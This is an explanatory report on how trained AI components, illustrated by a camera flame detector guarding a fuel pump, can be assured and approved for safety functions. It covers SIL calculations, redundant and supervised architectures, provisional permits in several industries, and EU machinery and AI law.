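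The proven-in-use argument also can't be used to put a new component on the road, because it requires a record from earlier use, such as in previous car models, another safety-related industry or a mass-market product. Schlummer points out that the standard contradicts itself by offering the argument for components that predate it while excluding them from its scope. Some experts concluded that nobody could ever use the argument.

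For trained models, the main obstacle is that the component must not change. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) concludes that these conditions can keep machine learning components from improving quickly, because the software must stay bit-for-bit identical and retraining is not allowed.

 

Schlummer describes a slightly more lenient rule that treats a change as non-critical if the manufacturer shows that it definitely does not affect safety, though few manufacturers could show this for a retrained flame detector.

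Operating hours are also weak evidence for a function that a plant rarely needs. If each pump has a fire every 20 years, 12 million hours of service include about 68 fires, and the interim limit of 4 million hours includes only about 23. A camera that misses one fire in 20 has a 31% chance of catching all 23. The manufacturer also counts the hours and failures itself. Analog Devices warns that spare units in storage can inflate the hours and that redundancy can hide failures. If an infrared detector closes the valve in time, nobody may notice that the camera missed the fire.

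### Permission before the evidence is complete

Aviation, railways, nuclear power and California's driverless cars all have permissions for equipment that nobody has fully assured.

| Permission | Entry condition | Evidence gathered | How it ends | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU permit to fly | The aircraft can fly safely under approved conditions | Flight-test results, if it is a prototype | Usually after 12 months at most, or with certification | The aviation authority |
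| EU railway authorisation with a deadline | The applicant cannot fully prove compliance in advance | Performance in real service | The applicant confirms the estimate by the deadline | The railway safety authority |
| British nuclear commissioning | A safety justification for the next stage | Test results from the current stage | The regulator consents to the next stage | The operator or ONR |
| California driverless permit | Earlier tests and an application for the stage | Reports on mileage and collisions | The company applies for the next permit | The state's vehicle and transport regulators |

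A permit to fly covers aircraft that don't meet the airworthiness requirements or whose makers haven't yet shown compliance. The approved conditions can restrict the route, the airspace, the crew and whether anyone else may be on board, so a prototype flies with test pilots and no paying passengers. The permit limits how many people bear the risk without making the prototype safer, and those on board know about the risk.

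Railway rules treat test runs and regular service differently. For test runs, a national safety authority can issue a temporary authorisation where national law requires one, and the company that manages the track sets operating conditions. For service, the EU's 2018 regulation on vehicle authorisation generally rules out time-limited conditions, except when the applicant cannot completely prove compliance beforehand or the technical rules require only a plausible estimate. The authority may then require the estimate to be confirmed in real service within a set period. This comes close to what supporters of provisional AI approval want, but the train's maker has already proved everything it could in advance.

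Nuclear reactors are commissioned in stages, with evidence of safety gathered before the more hazardous tests begin. Britain's standard site licence requires operators to divide commissioning into stages where appropriate, and ONR can create a hold point by requiring its consent before a stage starts. France's regulator authorised the start-up of the Flamanville 3 reactor in May 2024 but kept hold points at the first chain reaction and at 25% and 80% of full power. The chain reaction began that September, and the reactor reached full power in December 2025.

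The pump's owner could use hold points too. At first the camera would only record, while the infrared detector closed the valve. After a set number of test fires, the camera could also warn an operator, and after more tests it could close the valve alongside the infrared detector. Someone other than the supplier would have to agree to each step.

Completing a trial period would not by itself be a good reason to move on. The chance of a real fire in three months is only about one in 80, so the owner would learn how often steam or sunlight causes false alarms but almost certainly nothing about missed fires. Even a short trial could be unsafe. If the camera were the pump's only protection and missed every fire, the expected number of spreading fires in those three months would equal the number the owner tolerates over 50 years.

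### Driverless cars in California

California's Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for tests with a safety driver, tests without one, and deployment. The state's Public Utilities Commission decides whether a company may carry paying passengers. On 10 August 2023, the commission let Cruise and Waymo charge for driverless rides at any hour throughout San Francisco. Both companies had applied after running more limited services. The city's fire department had complained about cars getting in the way of its crews.

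Cruise's permission lasted eleven weeks. Within days, one of its cars collided with a fire engine, and the DMV asked the company to halve its fleet. On 2 October, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about six metres as it pulled over. On 24 October, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing. It cited danger to the public and said Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise kept its permit for tests with a safety driver, so the suspension moved it down a stage without banning it outright.

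Regulators expanded Waymo's permissions at the company's request. In March 2024, the commission accepted an updated passenger safety plan that extended the paid service to Los Angeles and the peninsula south of San Francisco. In November 2025, the DMV approved a much larger area for driverless operation in the San Francisco Bay Area and Southern California.

The California stages show that regulators can withdraw permission quickly, at least when a crash is serious and public. It is harder to judge whether each expansion of permission is justified, because the rules set no fixed number of failure-free miles. Deaths are too rare at this scale to be a useful measure, so companies and regulators also look at what Bishop and colleagues call leading indicators, such as near misses and handovers to a human driver. How well these predict accidents is still uncertain. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*,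 a mailing-list post from December 2025, Strigini complained that people still claim great levels of safety on seriously inadequate evidence.

### When temporary permission lasts

The main objection to provisional approval is that it tends to become permanent. Once a plant depends on a component, withdrawing it costs money immediately and may not prevent an accident. Temporary limits can also loosen gradually. When EASA consulted on its engine rules, Rolls-Royce pointed out that recent certifications had exceeded the 125-hour limit for new controls, and EASA acknowledged that it had accepted figures such as 300 hours with adequate justification. The longer intervals may well have been safe, but applicants have more reason to ask for longer limits than for shorter ones.

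In 2011, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gave accelerated approval to Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, on condition that the manufacturer confirm the benefit in a further trial. The trial's results, released in 2019, showed no benefit. The FDA proposed withdrawing the approval in 2020, but it lasted until April 2023 because it had no expiry date and the manufacturer contested the proposal. In late 2022, Congress authorized the FDA to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval.

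A provisional permit for the flame detector could avoid this by expiring on a set date unless it is renewed. The controller could stop accepting the camera's signal on that date, and the supplier would have to apply for renewal with new evidence. The permit should state in advance how many test fires the camera must detect and what would end the trial early, such as a single missed fire. A cap on the number of pumps would keep the supplier from building up a large number of customers who all need a renewal.

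The regulator or assessor must also be able to refuse without shutting down the plant, so the owner should leave the infrared detector in place until the camera has passed. If she has already removed it, the pump has to stop when the permit runs out, and everyone involved will want an extension.

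## How can a weaker AI component be built into a stronger safety function?

A camera that can't meet SIL 2 can still be used alongside equipment that does. If an infrared detector can close the valve whatever the camera does, the fuel pump's owner has to show that the whole function meets SIL 2 and that the camera can't make it worse, but not that the camera meets SIL 2 by itself.

According to the Bureau of Indian Standards text of ISO/IEC TR 5469, designing a system to tolerate a failure of its AI is preferable to only improving the AI. The text describes three designs. A supervisor can keep the AI's outputs within safe limits, a simpler backup can take over when something goes wrong, or several channels can run in parallel. One may be enough, but designers can also combine them. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) uses all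 three for hydrogen refuelling. A voter combines the outputs of the AI, an independent monitor watches its inputs and internal processes, and operators in the control room can override the result.

### A supervisor that limits the output

Suppose a second AI model sets the speed of the fuel pump to save energy. A conventional supervisor measures the pressure in the pipe and slows the pump whenever the pressure gets too close to the limit. A bad choice by the model then wastes energy but can't burst the pipe.

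The limits are hard to set. ISO and IEC warn that simple limits can restrict a model so much that it only imitates the limiter, and the plant then gains nothing from the AI. Limits that are too loose act too late, because the pressure keeps rising briefly after the pump slows. Control engineers can calculate the set of states from which conventional control can still keep the pressure safe, and have the supervisor intervene at the edge of that set.

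Morikawa and Matsubara compare this design with four others in *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*. If the supervisor is sufficiently independent of the model, developers can treat the model as not safety-related, but the supervisor then has to meet the SIL that the model would have needed. To show independence, developers have to look for causes that could disable both and for faults that could spread from one to the other. The design needs extra hardware, but it makes retraining much easier. Since safety doesn't depend on the model, developers who retrain it only have to repeat the integration tests.

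*AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), a case study of a model that estimates how much charge a battery has left, adds that the supervisor must be able to intervene whichever way the model fails. Otherwise, some of the safety requirements still apply to the model.

A supervisor for the flame detector can't meet this condition. The camera's model outputs either "fire" or "no fire", and both are always acceptable. To recognise a wrong "no fire", the supervisor would have to be a flame detector itself. It could still check that the lamp is on and that new pictures keep arriving. Output limits therefore suit AI that controls something measurable much better than AI that interprets pictures.

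### A fallback, and a reason to switch to it

In a fallback design, the AI component runs until a monitor switches control to a simpler, safer controller. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes a version of this design for deep learning. The learned components run on an ordinary operating system, while the safety-critical functions run in a protected area of the same computer. The monitor makes the switch when it detects a potentially unsafe state or odd behaviour by the network. The design worked in both of the study's trial applications.

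The pump's fallback is to shut down. A car on a motorway or an aircraft can't do that, so its monitor has to switch to the backup controller while that controller can still reach a safe state.

The monitor also has to detect inputs that the model can't handle reliably. ISO and IEC consider simple limits on inputs unlikely to find gaps in the training data, particularly when inputs have many dimensions, as pictures do. For example, a picture of a clean-burning gas flame can have normal brightness and contrast even if the training data included no such flames. The model's confidence is also a poor guide, because classifiers often give wrong answers with high confidence.

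Developers can add a separate estimate of how likely the model is to be wrong under the current conditions, or measure how similar new pictures are to the training data. Schneider, Reich and colleagues (2024) report in *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems* that the estimated uncertainty is often so high that the system would intervene too often. If the pump's camera takes ten pictures a second and the monitor wrongly rejects one in 10,000, it stops the pump 86 times a day. The monitor could prevent many of these shutdowns by combining its estimates over two seconds before it reacts. But if the valve has to close within five seconds of a flame appearing, the delay uses up two of those seconds.

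The monitor can itself use AI, but its developers then have to justify how independent it is of the model. A second network trained on the same labelled pictures to predict the first one's mistakes may be just as unreliable on hydrogen flames.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a more modest role for such estimates. They can help a system stop relying on a model once there is no longer evidence that the model is competent, but they don't guarantee safety. The decision should also draw on earlier tests of where the model becomes unreliable. If the camera missed fires in steam during those tests, a humidity meter is a better trigger than a general measure of how unfamiliar the input is.

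### Two detectors side by side

Parallel channels suit the pump better, because either detector can close the valve. Suppose the camera's channel has a PFD of 0.05, which 59 test fires without a miss can support, and the infrared channel has a PFD of 0.005. Each has its own controller and valve. If they fail independently, the chance that both miss a fire is

0.05 × 0.005 = 0.00025

This is one fire in 4,000, which is in the SIL 3 band, although the channels alone are only in the SIL 1 and SIL 2 bands.

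But thick smoke could blind both detectors. If this happens in one fire in 1,000, the total rises to 0.00025 + 0.001 = 0.00125, which is in the SIL 2 band.

| Camera's PFD | Chance that smoke blinds both | PFD of the whole function | Band |
|---|---|---|---|
| No camera | – | 0.005 | SIL 2 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 0.00025 | SIL 3 |
| 0.05 | 0.001 | 0.00125 | SIL 2 |
| 0.005 | 0.001 | 0.00103 | SIL 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.0035 | SIL 2 |

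When the camera and the infrared detector can fail from a shared cause, a better camera hardly helps. Cutting its miss rate by a factor of ten lowers the total from 0.00125 to about 0.00103. But even a camera that misses half of all fires makes the function somewhat better than the infrared detector alone.

To stay in the SIL 3 band, the owner has to keep the probability of failure from shared causes below 0.00075. Showing this by testing at 95% confidence would take about 4,000 fires in which at least one detector responds, more than the 2,995 needed to demonstrate SIL 3 directly. Her argument that the detectors fail independently therefore has to rest mainly on how they work and how they are built and maintained.

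ISO and IEC recommend making redundant AI channels as different as possible, for example by using different teams, training data, labelling rules and sensors. The chip maker Microchip also advises against shared power supplies and shared maintenance procedures. At the pump, for example, a technician might cloud the windows of both detectors by cleaning them with the same unsuitable solvent.

The report for ONR gives a similar calculation for five sensors that are each right 90% of the time. If their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 99.1% of the time. But all five may miss an object that was absent from the training data. Rain is less of a problem because it tends to cause different errors in different sensors, so comparing the sensors' outputs reveals them.

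Taking more pictures with one camera helps less than adding a second type of sensor. In tracking results that the report for ONR cites, the most accurate of four programs missed 24% of the people in the average picture and lost 22% of the people for at least four-fifths of the time they were in view. If the misses had been random, it would have lost hardly anyone for that long.

How the detectors are combined also matters. Suppose the owner, to reduce false alarms, has the valve close only if both detectors report a fire. The function then fails whenever either detector misses the fire, so its PFD is about 0.055. Adding the camera in this way would lower the function from SIL 2 to SIL 1.

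### What the rules allow for a second channel

The function needs more than a PFD of 0.00025 to reach SIL 3. Analog Devices' *When Two Isn't Better Than One* lists three separate requirements in IEC 61508: the dangerous failure rate must be low enough, the design must be sufficiently free of errors, and the hardware must meet minimum requirements for its architecture. The architectural requirements cover how many faults the hardware can tolerate and what share of its failures are safe or detected, and they keep engineers from relying too heavily on calculated figures. The function's SIL is the lowest of the levels it reaches on the three requirements.

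IEC 61508 allows engineers to combine two components for stronger protection against design errors. If both have a systematic capability of SC N and are sufficiently independent, the pair counts as SC N+1. Kenexis' *Systematic safety integrity* explains that this rule applies if a design fault in one component can't make the safety function fail without a second fault in the other. Engineers must justify the independence with a common-cause analysis.

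Engineers can use this increase only once. Reeve explains that the combined rating is at most one step above the lowest rating in the group, however many components the group has. Three independent SC 2 detectors therefore reach SC 3, not SC 4.

Suppose the infrared detector is rated SC 2. What the owner can claim for the pair depends on the camera's rating.

| Camera's rating | Systematic capability available | Highest SIL the owner can claim |
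|---|---|---|
| None | SC 2, from the infrared detector alone | SIL 2 |
| SC 1 | SC 2 | SIL 2 |
| SC 2 | SC 3 | SIL 3, if the PFD and the architecture also qualify |

An unrated AI channel gets no credit under this rule, however many test fires the camera has detected, because the rule starts at SC 1. The owner could get at most the process industry's risk reduction factor of 10, if she runs the camera in the ordinary control system as a separate layer of protection.

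An SC 1 camera would be valuable at a plant where the infrared detector is also only SC 1, because two independent SC 1 detectors would reach the SC 2 that the pump needs. The camera's developer would still have to meet all the requirements for SC 1, and the additional requirements for a large image model are not yet available.

*Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) points out that a system can be more reliable than its parts. In the car industry, ISO 26262 lets manufacturers divide a safety requirement between independent components. They can split ASIL D into B and B or into C and A, ASIL C into B and A, and ASIL B into A and A. If A counts as 1 and D as 4, the parts add up to the original requirement. Two ASIL B components can therefore replace one that is two levels higher, whereas IEC 61508 allows an increase of only one level.

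ISO 26262 also allows a manufacturer to combine a component at ASIL D with one at QM (ordinary quality management). QM counts as 0 in this sum, so the ASIL D component must meet the whole requirement. An unrated AI channel therefore gets no credit in a car either, although the manufacturer may install it.

The independence of a system's channels can change when a car receives new hardware or software. According to *Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems* (2026), earlier research has shown that a system can check the independence and diversity of its channels while it runs and choose suitable monitoring and voting.

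Using several unrated models doesn't solve the problem. Morikawa and Matsubara suggest that three or more independent models might be acceptable, because ISO 26262 doesn't require safety measures against three or more simultaneous independent faults. But they concede that each model may still need the measures against design faults that the original level requires. They roughly score the cost and difficulty of each approach, where lower is better, and give redundant models 11 points and a supervised model 7.

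### A network with a table of corrections

In the designs so far, safety depends on something other than the AI. A "safety net" lets a neural network give most of the answers, because developers have checked every one of them. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, August 2026), a study from the German Aerospace Center, tested the method on two simplified systems that tell pilots how to avoid a collision, one by turning and the other by climbing or descending.

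In this case, engineers know the right answers in advance because a program calculates the best advice for each combination of distances, angles, speeds and other inputs, and stores it in a table. The table for a more complete system needs at least 4 GiB of memory, while a recent flight computer has 512 MB.

To save space, developers train networks to reproduce the table. They then test the networks on every point in the table and store the correct answer in a second table wherever a network is wrong. In flight, the system checks the second table first and uses a network only if it finds no entry. The system's output is therefore correct at every point of the original table.

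| | Turning | Climbing or descending |
|---|---|---|
| Number of networks | 40 | 9 |
| Points checked | 2.2 million | 36 million |
| Points the networks get right, on average | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the corrections | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

A poor network needs more corrections, which makes the system larger but not less safe. The training data include every case, so the developers also don't need to estimate how well the networks will handle new data, which is one of EASA's most difficult objectives. For the same reason, they deliberately test the networks on the training data, which would be a serious mistake with the flame detector.

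The guarantee covers only the points in the table. The system rounds every real situation to the nearest point, and nobody has shown that the advice is right between points. An earlier study of safety nets proved agreement over continuous regions, but for a narrower set of situations. The simplified turning system also assumes that both aircraft fly at 200 feet per second. Christensen and colleagues warn against using the sizes they report as estimates for a production system, which would have far more points.

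The savings are also less impressive than a comparison with 4 GiB suggests. A plain table of the same points, with one byte for each piece of advice, would take about 2 MiB for turning and 35 MiB for climbing or descending, which is smaller than the safety net in each case. Christensen and colleagues expect more compact storage to reduce the larger safety net to about 20 MiB, but the method has yet to show a clear advantage at a realistic size.

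Nobody could write the table for a camera. Even with only 32 by 32 pixels, each either black or white, there are about 10³⁰⁸ possible images, and no program can calculate which of them show a fire. Safety nets therefore suit networks that compress a known set of answers.

### Certificates that choose among approved modes

A conditional safety certificate, or ConSert, is useful when the right restrictions depend on conditions that change during operation. *WAP* (Schneider, Trapp and colleagues, 2021) explains the idea with a tractor that pulls a baler, a machine that packs hay into bales. The baler can control the tractor's speed and steering, but the two may come from different manufacturers who have never tested them together.

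Before the machines are sold, an independent expert or authorised body checks the safety argument and approves several modes of operation. Each mode has conditions that are either true or false. In the field, the machines exchange their certificates, check the conditions and determine which modes are available.

One hazard is that the tractor moves off by itself while it is supposed to stand still. Near houses, where bystanders are more common, protection against this has to meet level d on the agricultural safety scale. Elsewhere, level c is enough. The example therefore has three modes:

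- With level d protection, all automatic features are available everywhere.
- With level c, they are available only in certain areas.
- Otherwise, the machines can do very little automatically, for example no steering and no starting from standstill.

The tractor might use satellite positioning and a map to determine where it is, but this equipment then has to be dependable too.

The pump's controller could use the same method. An earlier calculation set a maximum PFD of 0.005 if people work near the pump and 0.05 if nobody can be there. The infrared channel meets the first limit and the camera's channel meets the second.

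| What the controller finds | What it allows |
|---|---|
| The infrared channel works | The pump runs and people may work nearby |
| Only the camera's channel works, the lamp is on and there is no steam | The pump runs while the gate is locked |
| Neither is true | The pump stops |

The assessor still gives a yes or no for each mode, and the camera has to pass for SIL 1 before the owner can use the second mode. But the owner doesn't have to stop the pump whenever the infrared detector needs a repair. The controller can only choose among modes already approved, so an assessor can examine the whole scheme in advance.

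*CUBICS* (2026) replaces the true-or-false guarantees with graded ones. For each situation, a component gives the probability that its safety claim holds and how uncertain that probability is. Later components take these as inputs. This could distinguish a little steam from a lot, but the assessor would have to trust the probabilities for each situation, including rare situations with few test fires. Someone would still have to decide which probability is high enough to keep the pump running.

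### When the AI still adds safety

The main objection to most of these designs is that the safety claim depends on the conventional equipment. Schneider, Reich and colleagues accept this. They see no way to get hard evidence that a neural network will work as intended in every situation, so they assign responsibility for safety to other channels. At the pump, the infrared detector has to qualify for SIL 2 with or without the camera, so the assessor does not have to decide whether the camera is good enough.

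This is correct for the SIL, but the camera can still stop fires from spreading. On average, a fire spreads once every 4,000 years with the infrared detector alone and once every 16,000 years with both detectors, if smoke blinds both in one fire in 1,000. The owner gets no formal credit for this improvement if the camera is unrated, so the rules give her little reason to buy one.

Early warnings about leaks can also help. If they prevent half of the fires, a fire spreads only once every 8,000 years, even if the camera never closes the valve. Schneider and colleagues similarly want the AI layers to work so well that the last, conventional layer rarely has to act.

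The report for ONR mentions a reverse arrangement in which AI takes over from conventional control for especially difficult tasks, such as dangerous aircraft manoeuvres. This could help where conventional control performs badly, but the AI can then cause harm, so it needs its own monitor.

The benefit disappears if the camera can block the infrared detector's signal, or if the owner neglects the detector because she trusts the camera. Suppose she tests the detector every four years instead of every year, so its PFD rises from 0.005 to about 0.02. While the camera works as expected, the two together still miss only about one fire in 500. But if the plant changes to a fuel whose flames the camera never recognises, a fire will spread once every 1,000 years, four times as often as the owner can tolerate. She should therefore maintain the infrared detector as if the camera were not there.

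## Does European product law leave room for a graded verdict?

The pump's owner can add a weak camera to a good infrared detector only if a supplier may sell her the camera. In the European Union, that depends on product law, which doesn't use SILs. It sets safety requirements, and a product may go on the market only if it meets them.

The European Union's requirements for machinery are in *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, which replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027. It covers whole machines and safety components sold separately, even if those components consist only of software. Aircraft, trains and cars have their own laws, but a camera that shuts off motor-driven fuel pumps could well be a safety component under the regulation.

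Before selling the product, the manufacturer signs a declaration that it has shown the product meets the applicable requirements. It takes legal responsibility for compliance and puts the CE marking on the product. There is no declaration for a product that meets only most of the requirements.

The few exceptions don't help the pump's owner. Companies may display a non-conforming product at a trade fair if a visible sign makes clear that it doesn't conform. The regulation doesn't cover machinery built for temporary research use in laboratories. Special procedures can apply in an EU-wide emergency, but only to goods that the EU has designated as relevant to the crisis.

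### Machinery moves out of the AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, classifies an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component of a product covered by certain EU laws and the product requires third-party assessment. As passed in 2024, the act would have imposed its own requirements on such a component in a machine, on top of those in the Machinery Regulation.

The European Union changed this with the Digital Omnibus on AI, which came into force on 27 July 2026. AI in machinery can still be high-risk, but most of the AI Act's duties no longer apply to it directly. Instead, the European Commission has to write corresponding requirements into the Machinery Regulation, including requirements on risk management, training data, accuracy, quality management and monitoring after sale. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial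 intelligence*, a summary of the law, describes the aim as removing overlaps while keeping an equivalent level of health and safety. KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a notice from a German commission on occupational safety and standards, says the machinery amendment came at short notice and remained contentious for a long time.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | Machinery follows its own law for most AI requirements |
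| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation replaces the directive |
| 2 August 2027 | Every member state must have an AI sandbox in operation |
| 2 August 2028 | Latest date for the new AI requirements in machinery law |

The Machinery Regulation may therefore apply for up to 18 months without the AI Act's requirements. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an article by EUROGIP, a French organisation that works on occupational risks, stresses that the regulation's own requirements apply in full during this time.

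The Omnibus also clarifies which AI systems are safety components under the AI Act. A system that only optimises performance isn't one, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The model that sets the fuel pump's speed to save energy is a safety component if the wrong speed could burst the pipe. If an independent supervisor prevents that, the supplier can argue that the model isn't a safety component.

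### Is a frozen model "self-evolving"?

The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists six categories of product that a third party must always assess. One is safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". The third party is a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has authorised to do these assessments.

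It is unclear whether this category includes the flame detector, whose model no longer changes after training. Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation* that "self-evolving" could cover systems that learn during training or only those that keep adapting in service. Neither the Machinery Regulation nor the AI Act defines the term.

If the frozen camera is in the category, a notified body has to assess it and it is high-risk under the AI Act. If it isn't, and no other listed category applies, the supplier does its own assessment. The camera then isn't high-risk, because that label depends on third-party assessment, so the new AI requirements won't apply to it.

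The wording slightly favours the narrower reading, since "behaviour" that evolves sounds like behaviour that changes in use. But the reasons for strict assessment also apply to a frozen model. The regulation requires a notified body for products with a serious inherent risk if, for example, no suitable standards exist or the methods for assessing a new technology's risk are uncertain. The camera meets both of these conditions.

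The regulation therefore grades the scrutiny a product receives, not the verdict. Manufacturers assess ordinary products themselves. For one list of riskier products, they may do so only if they follow harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. For products on the strictest list, they always need a notified body. The Commission can move a category between the lists as knowledge improves, so a future supplier of flame detectors might need less outside assessment.

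### Three routes through a notified body

A manufacturer whose product is on the strictest list can choose between three routes.

| Route | What the notified body examines | Application to the flame detector |
|---|---|---|
| Type examination, then production control | The documentation and a sample of the product | One camera with one version of the model, which the supplier then reproduces |
| Full quality assurance | The manufacturer's quality management system | The supplier's procedures for collecting pictures, training, testing and release |
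| Unit verification | The individual product | The camera for one particular pump |

Type examination works well for a frozen model, because the supplier can easily check that every copy of the software is identical, but badly for a model that is retrained often, because each new version differs from the one the notified body examined.

Full quality assurance looks more convenient for a supplier that retrains often, since the notified body assesses how the supplier develops and releases products. But more then depends on the supplier's procedures, which would have to require, for instance, a record of how many versions failed before one passed.

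With unit verification, the notified body could consider the fuels and steam at the owner's pump. This answers the objection that the same model can pass at one plant and fail at another, but a supplier with 100 customers would need 100 examinations.

An owner might also retrain the camera on pictures from her own plant. The regulation treats her as the manufacturer if this is a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the original manufacturer did not plan, that creates or increases a risk, and that requires certain new protective measures. She then has to arrange a new assessment. Retraining that makes the model miss a few more fires might not meet this definition, even though the old test results no longer apply.

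### How conditions narrow a yes

Under Decision No 768/2008/EC, the EU's template for product laws, a type-examination certificate states any conditions for its validity. The EU based the Machinery Regulation's assessment procedures on this template. For the flame detector, the conditions could name the version of the model, the lens and the lamp.

But conditions can't replace missing evidence. Under the template, the notified body must refuse a certificate if the type doesn't meet the requirements. It can't approve the camera now on condition that the supplier shows next year that the camera is safe in steam.

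The manufacturer can also declare a narrower intended use. It could offer the camera only for indoor use, or only for safety functions up to SIL 1. The notified body then has to decide whether the camera is safe for that use. A capped claim is therefore compatible with European law, as long as the notified body finds the camera safe within the cap.

But a manufacturer can't exclude every difficulty in this way. The product must meet the requirements when people use it as intended "or under conditions which can reasonably be foreseen". If steam is common around fuel pumps, a sentence in the manual that limits the camera to clear air won't be enough. Protective devices take priority over warnings, so a humidity meter that stops the pump would make the restriction much more convincing.

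Member states can add their own rules to protect workers who install or use machinery, as long as these rules don't require changes that conflict with the regulation. A country could, for example, require a locked gate around pumps with AI flame detectors. That would restrict the use of a detector that had passed its assessment, without changing the verdict on the product.

### A SIL is evidence, not the legal test

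Legal requirements for machinery are often too general to use in engineering calculations. Adler and Klaes note that the old directive requires only that a software fault in a control system not lead to a hazardous situation. It sets no numerical limit, such as how many fires a detector may miss.

Harmonised standards fill this gap. European standards bodies write them at the Commission's request, and the EU publishes references to them in its Official Journal. The law then presumes that a product following such a standard meets the requirements the standard covers. Standards for machine controls use SILs or performance levels, so a SIL 2 rating can help show that a product conforms. But the law doesn't require such a rating, and a manufacturer may show conformity in another way. A good rating also doesn't show that the product meets requirements the standard leaves out.

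According to EUROGIP, there are no harmonised standards for AI under the Machinery Regulation yet. Their absence doesn't ban AI safety functions, but the flame detector's supplier can't rely on a presumption of conformity for the AI and has to convince the notified body directly. ISO/IEC TS 22440 may eventually provide methods for this, but an international specification doesn't create that presumption by itself.

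Until machinery has its own AI standards, products that follow the AI Act's harmonised standards will also be presumed under the Omnibus to meet machinery law's AI requirements. But those standards are late too, which is one reason the European Union postponed the rules for high-risk AI. The Commission can also write common specifications for machinery if the standards bodies refuse its request for standards, miss the deadline or deliver standards that don't comply with the request.

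The AI Act contains a requirement that resembles a SIL. Developers must test high-risk AI against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its intended purpose. Once the Commission applies this requirement to machinery, the supplier will have to set a pass mark before testing, such as no more than one missed fire in 200. A model that sometimes fails could then comply, but someone would still have to justify the threshold.

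### An argument with alarms

Locherer and colleagues, who work at two German universities and the sensor manufacturer ifm electronic, argue that fixed tests are poorly suited to trained models. In one existing type of test, for example, a sensor has to detect a black cylinder. A developer could train a model to recognise the cylinder without making it any better at detecting people.

They propose an assurance argument that developers build up during design and testing. Its claims should be precise enough to measure, and an assessor should be able to check each claim and its evidence separately, without repeating all the tests. After the sale, safety performance indicators track whether the claims still hold, as Adler and Klaes also propose. For a system that detects people, an indicator might raise an alarm after five missed detections in a row. The developers then look for the cause and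 update the system if necessary.

Locherer and colleagues call this the "missing link" for approval. They show that much of the material needed for such an argument overlaps with what the two laws require, including technical documentation, risk management, a quality management system and monitoring after sale. They describe the situation before the Omnibus, but the Commission now has to carry over most of the same AI requirements. They acknowledge that neither law mentions assurance arguments.

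The proposal would help a notified body find weak points, such as poor evidence that the test images resemble real fires at the pump. It would help less with deciding whether the camera meets the requirements, which the notified body must do before the first sale, because a well-organised argument doesn't establish how much evidence is enough. The indicators produce most of their data after that decision. Those data can show that a supplier should correct or withdraw a product, but they can't justify the first certificate unless they come from a trial or an earlier product.

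Indicators are also hard to use for missed fires, even if the owner lights a small test flame every month. If the camera starts missing one test flame in ten, she has a 72% chance of noticing within a year. If it misses one in 50, four times the pump's limit, her chance is only 22%.

They also suggest that the certification authority could create its own test data, representative of real use but unknown to the developer. This would do more to strengthen the verdict.

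Cost is another problem. Locherer and colleagues expect smaller companies to struggle with the tools and processes their approach needs. According to the European Union, about 98% of companies in the machinery sector are small or medium-sized. Customers would also have to install monitoring systems they may not want.

### Testing before approval

European law allows some restricted operation before the verdict, in AI sandboxes. A sandbox is a controlled environment in which a company develops and tests a system for a limited time, under a plan agreed with the authorities, and the tests can take place in real conditions. But for machinery, the sandbox rules apply only once the Commission has written the AI Act's requirements into machinery law, so a supplier of flame detectors may have to wait until 2028.

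The Omnibus created a second option in a new Article 60a of the AI Act, which lets member states allow companies to test AI in machinery in real conditions outside a sandbox. The country must adopt a framework that ensures a high level of protection for health and safety, and notify the Commission before using it. The company must agree a test plan with the responsible authority. The AI Act's general rules also limit these tests to six months, with a possible extension of six more.

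At the fuel pump, the camera could run for a year while the infrared detector still controlled the valve. As with a three-month trial, the supplier would learn about false alarms but almost nothing about missed fires. To see 59 real fires in that year, it would have to test at about 1,180 pumps, so it still needs staged fires.

Like the trial permissions in transport and nuclear power, Article 60a lets a system run in real conditions before the evidence is complete. But it is narrower than most of them, because its stated purpose is to check whether the system meets the requirements. It doesn't let the owner keep relying on the camera after the test while the supplier collects the remaining evidence.
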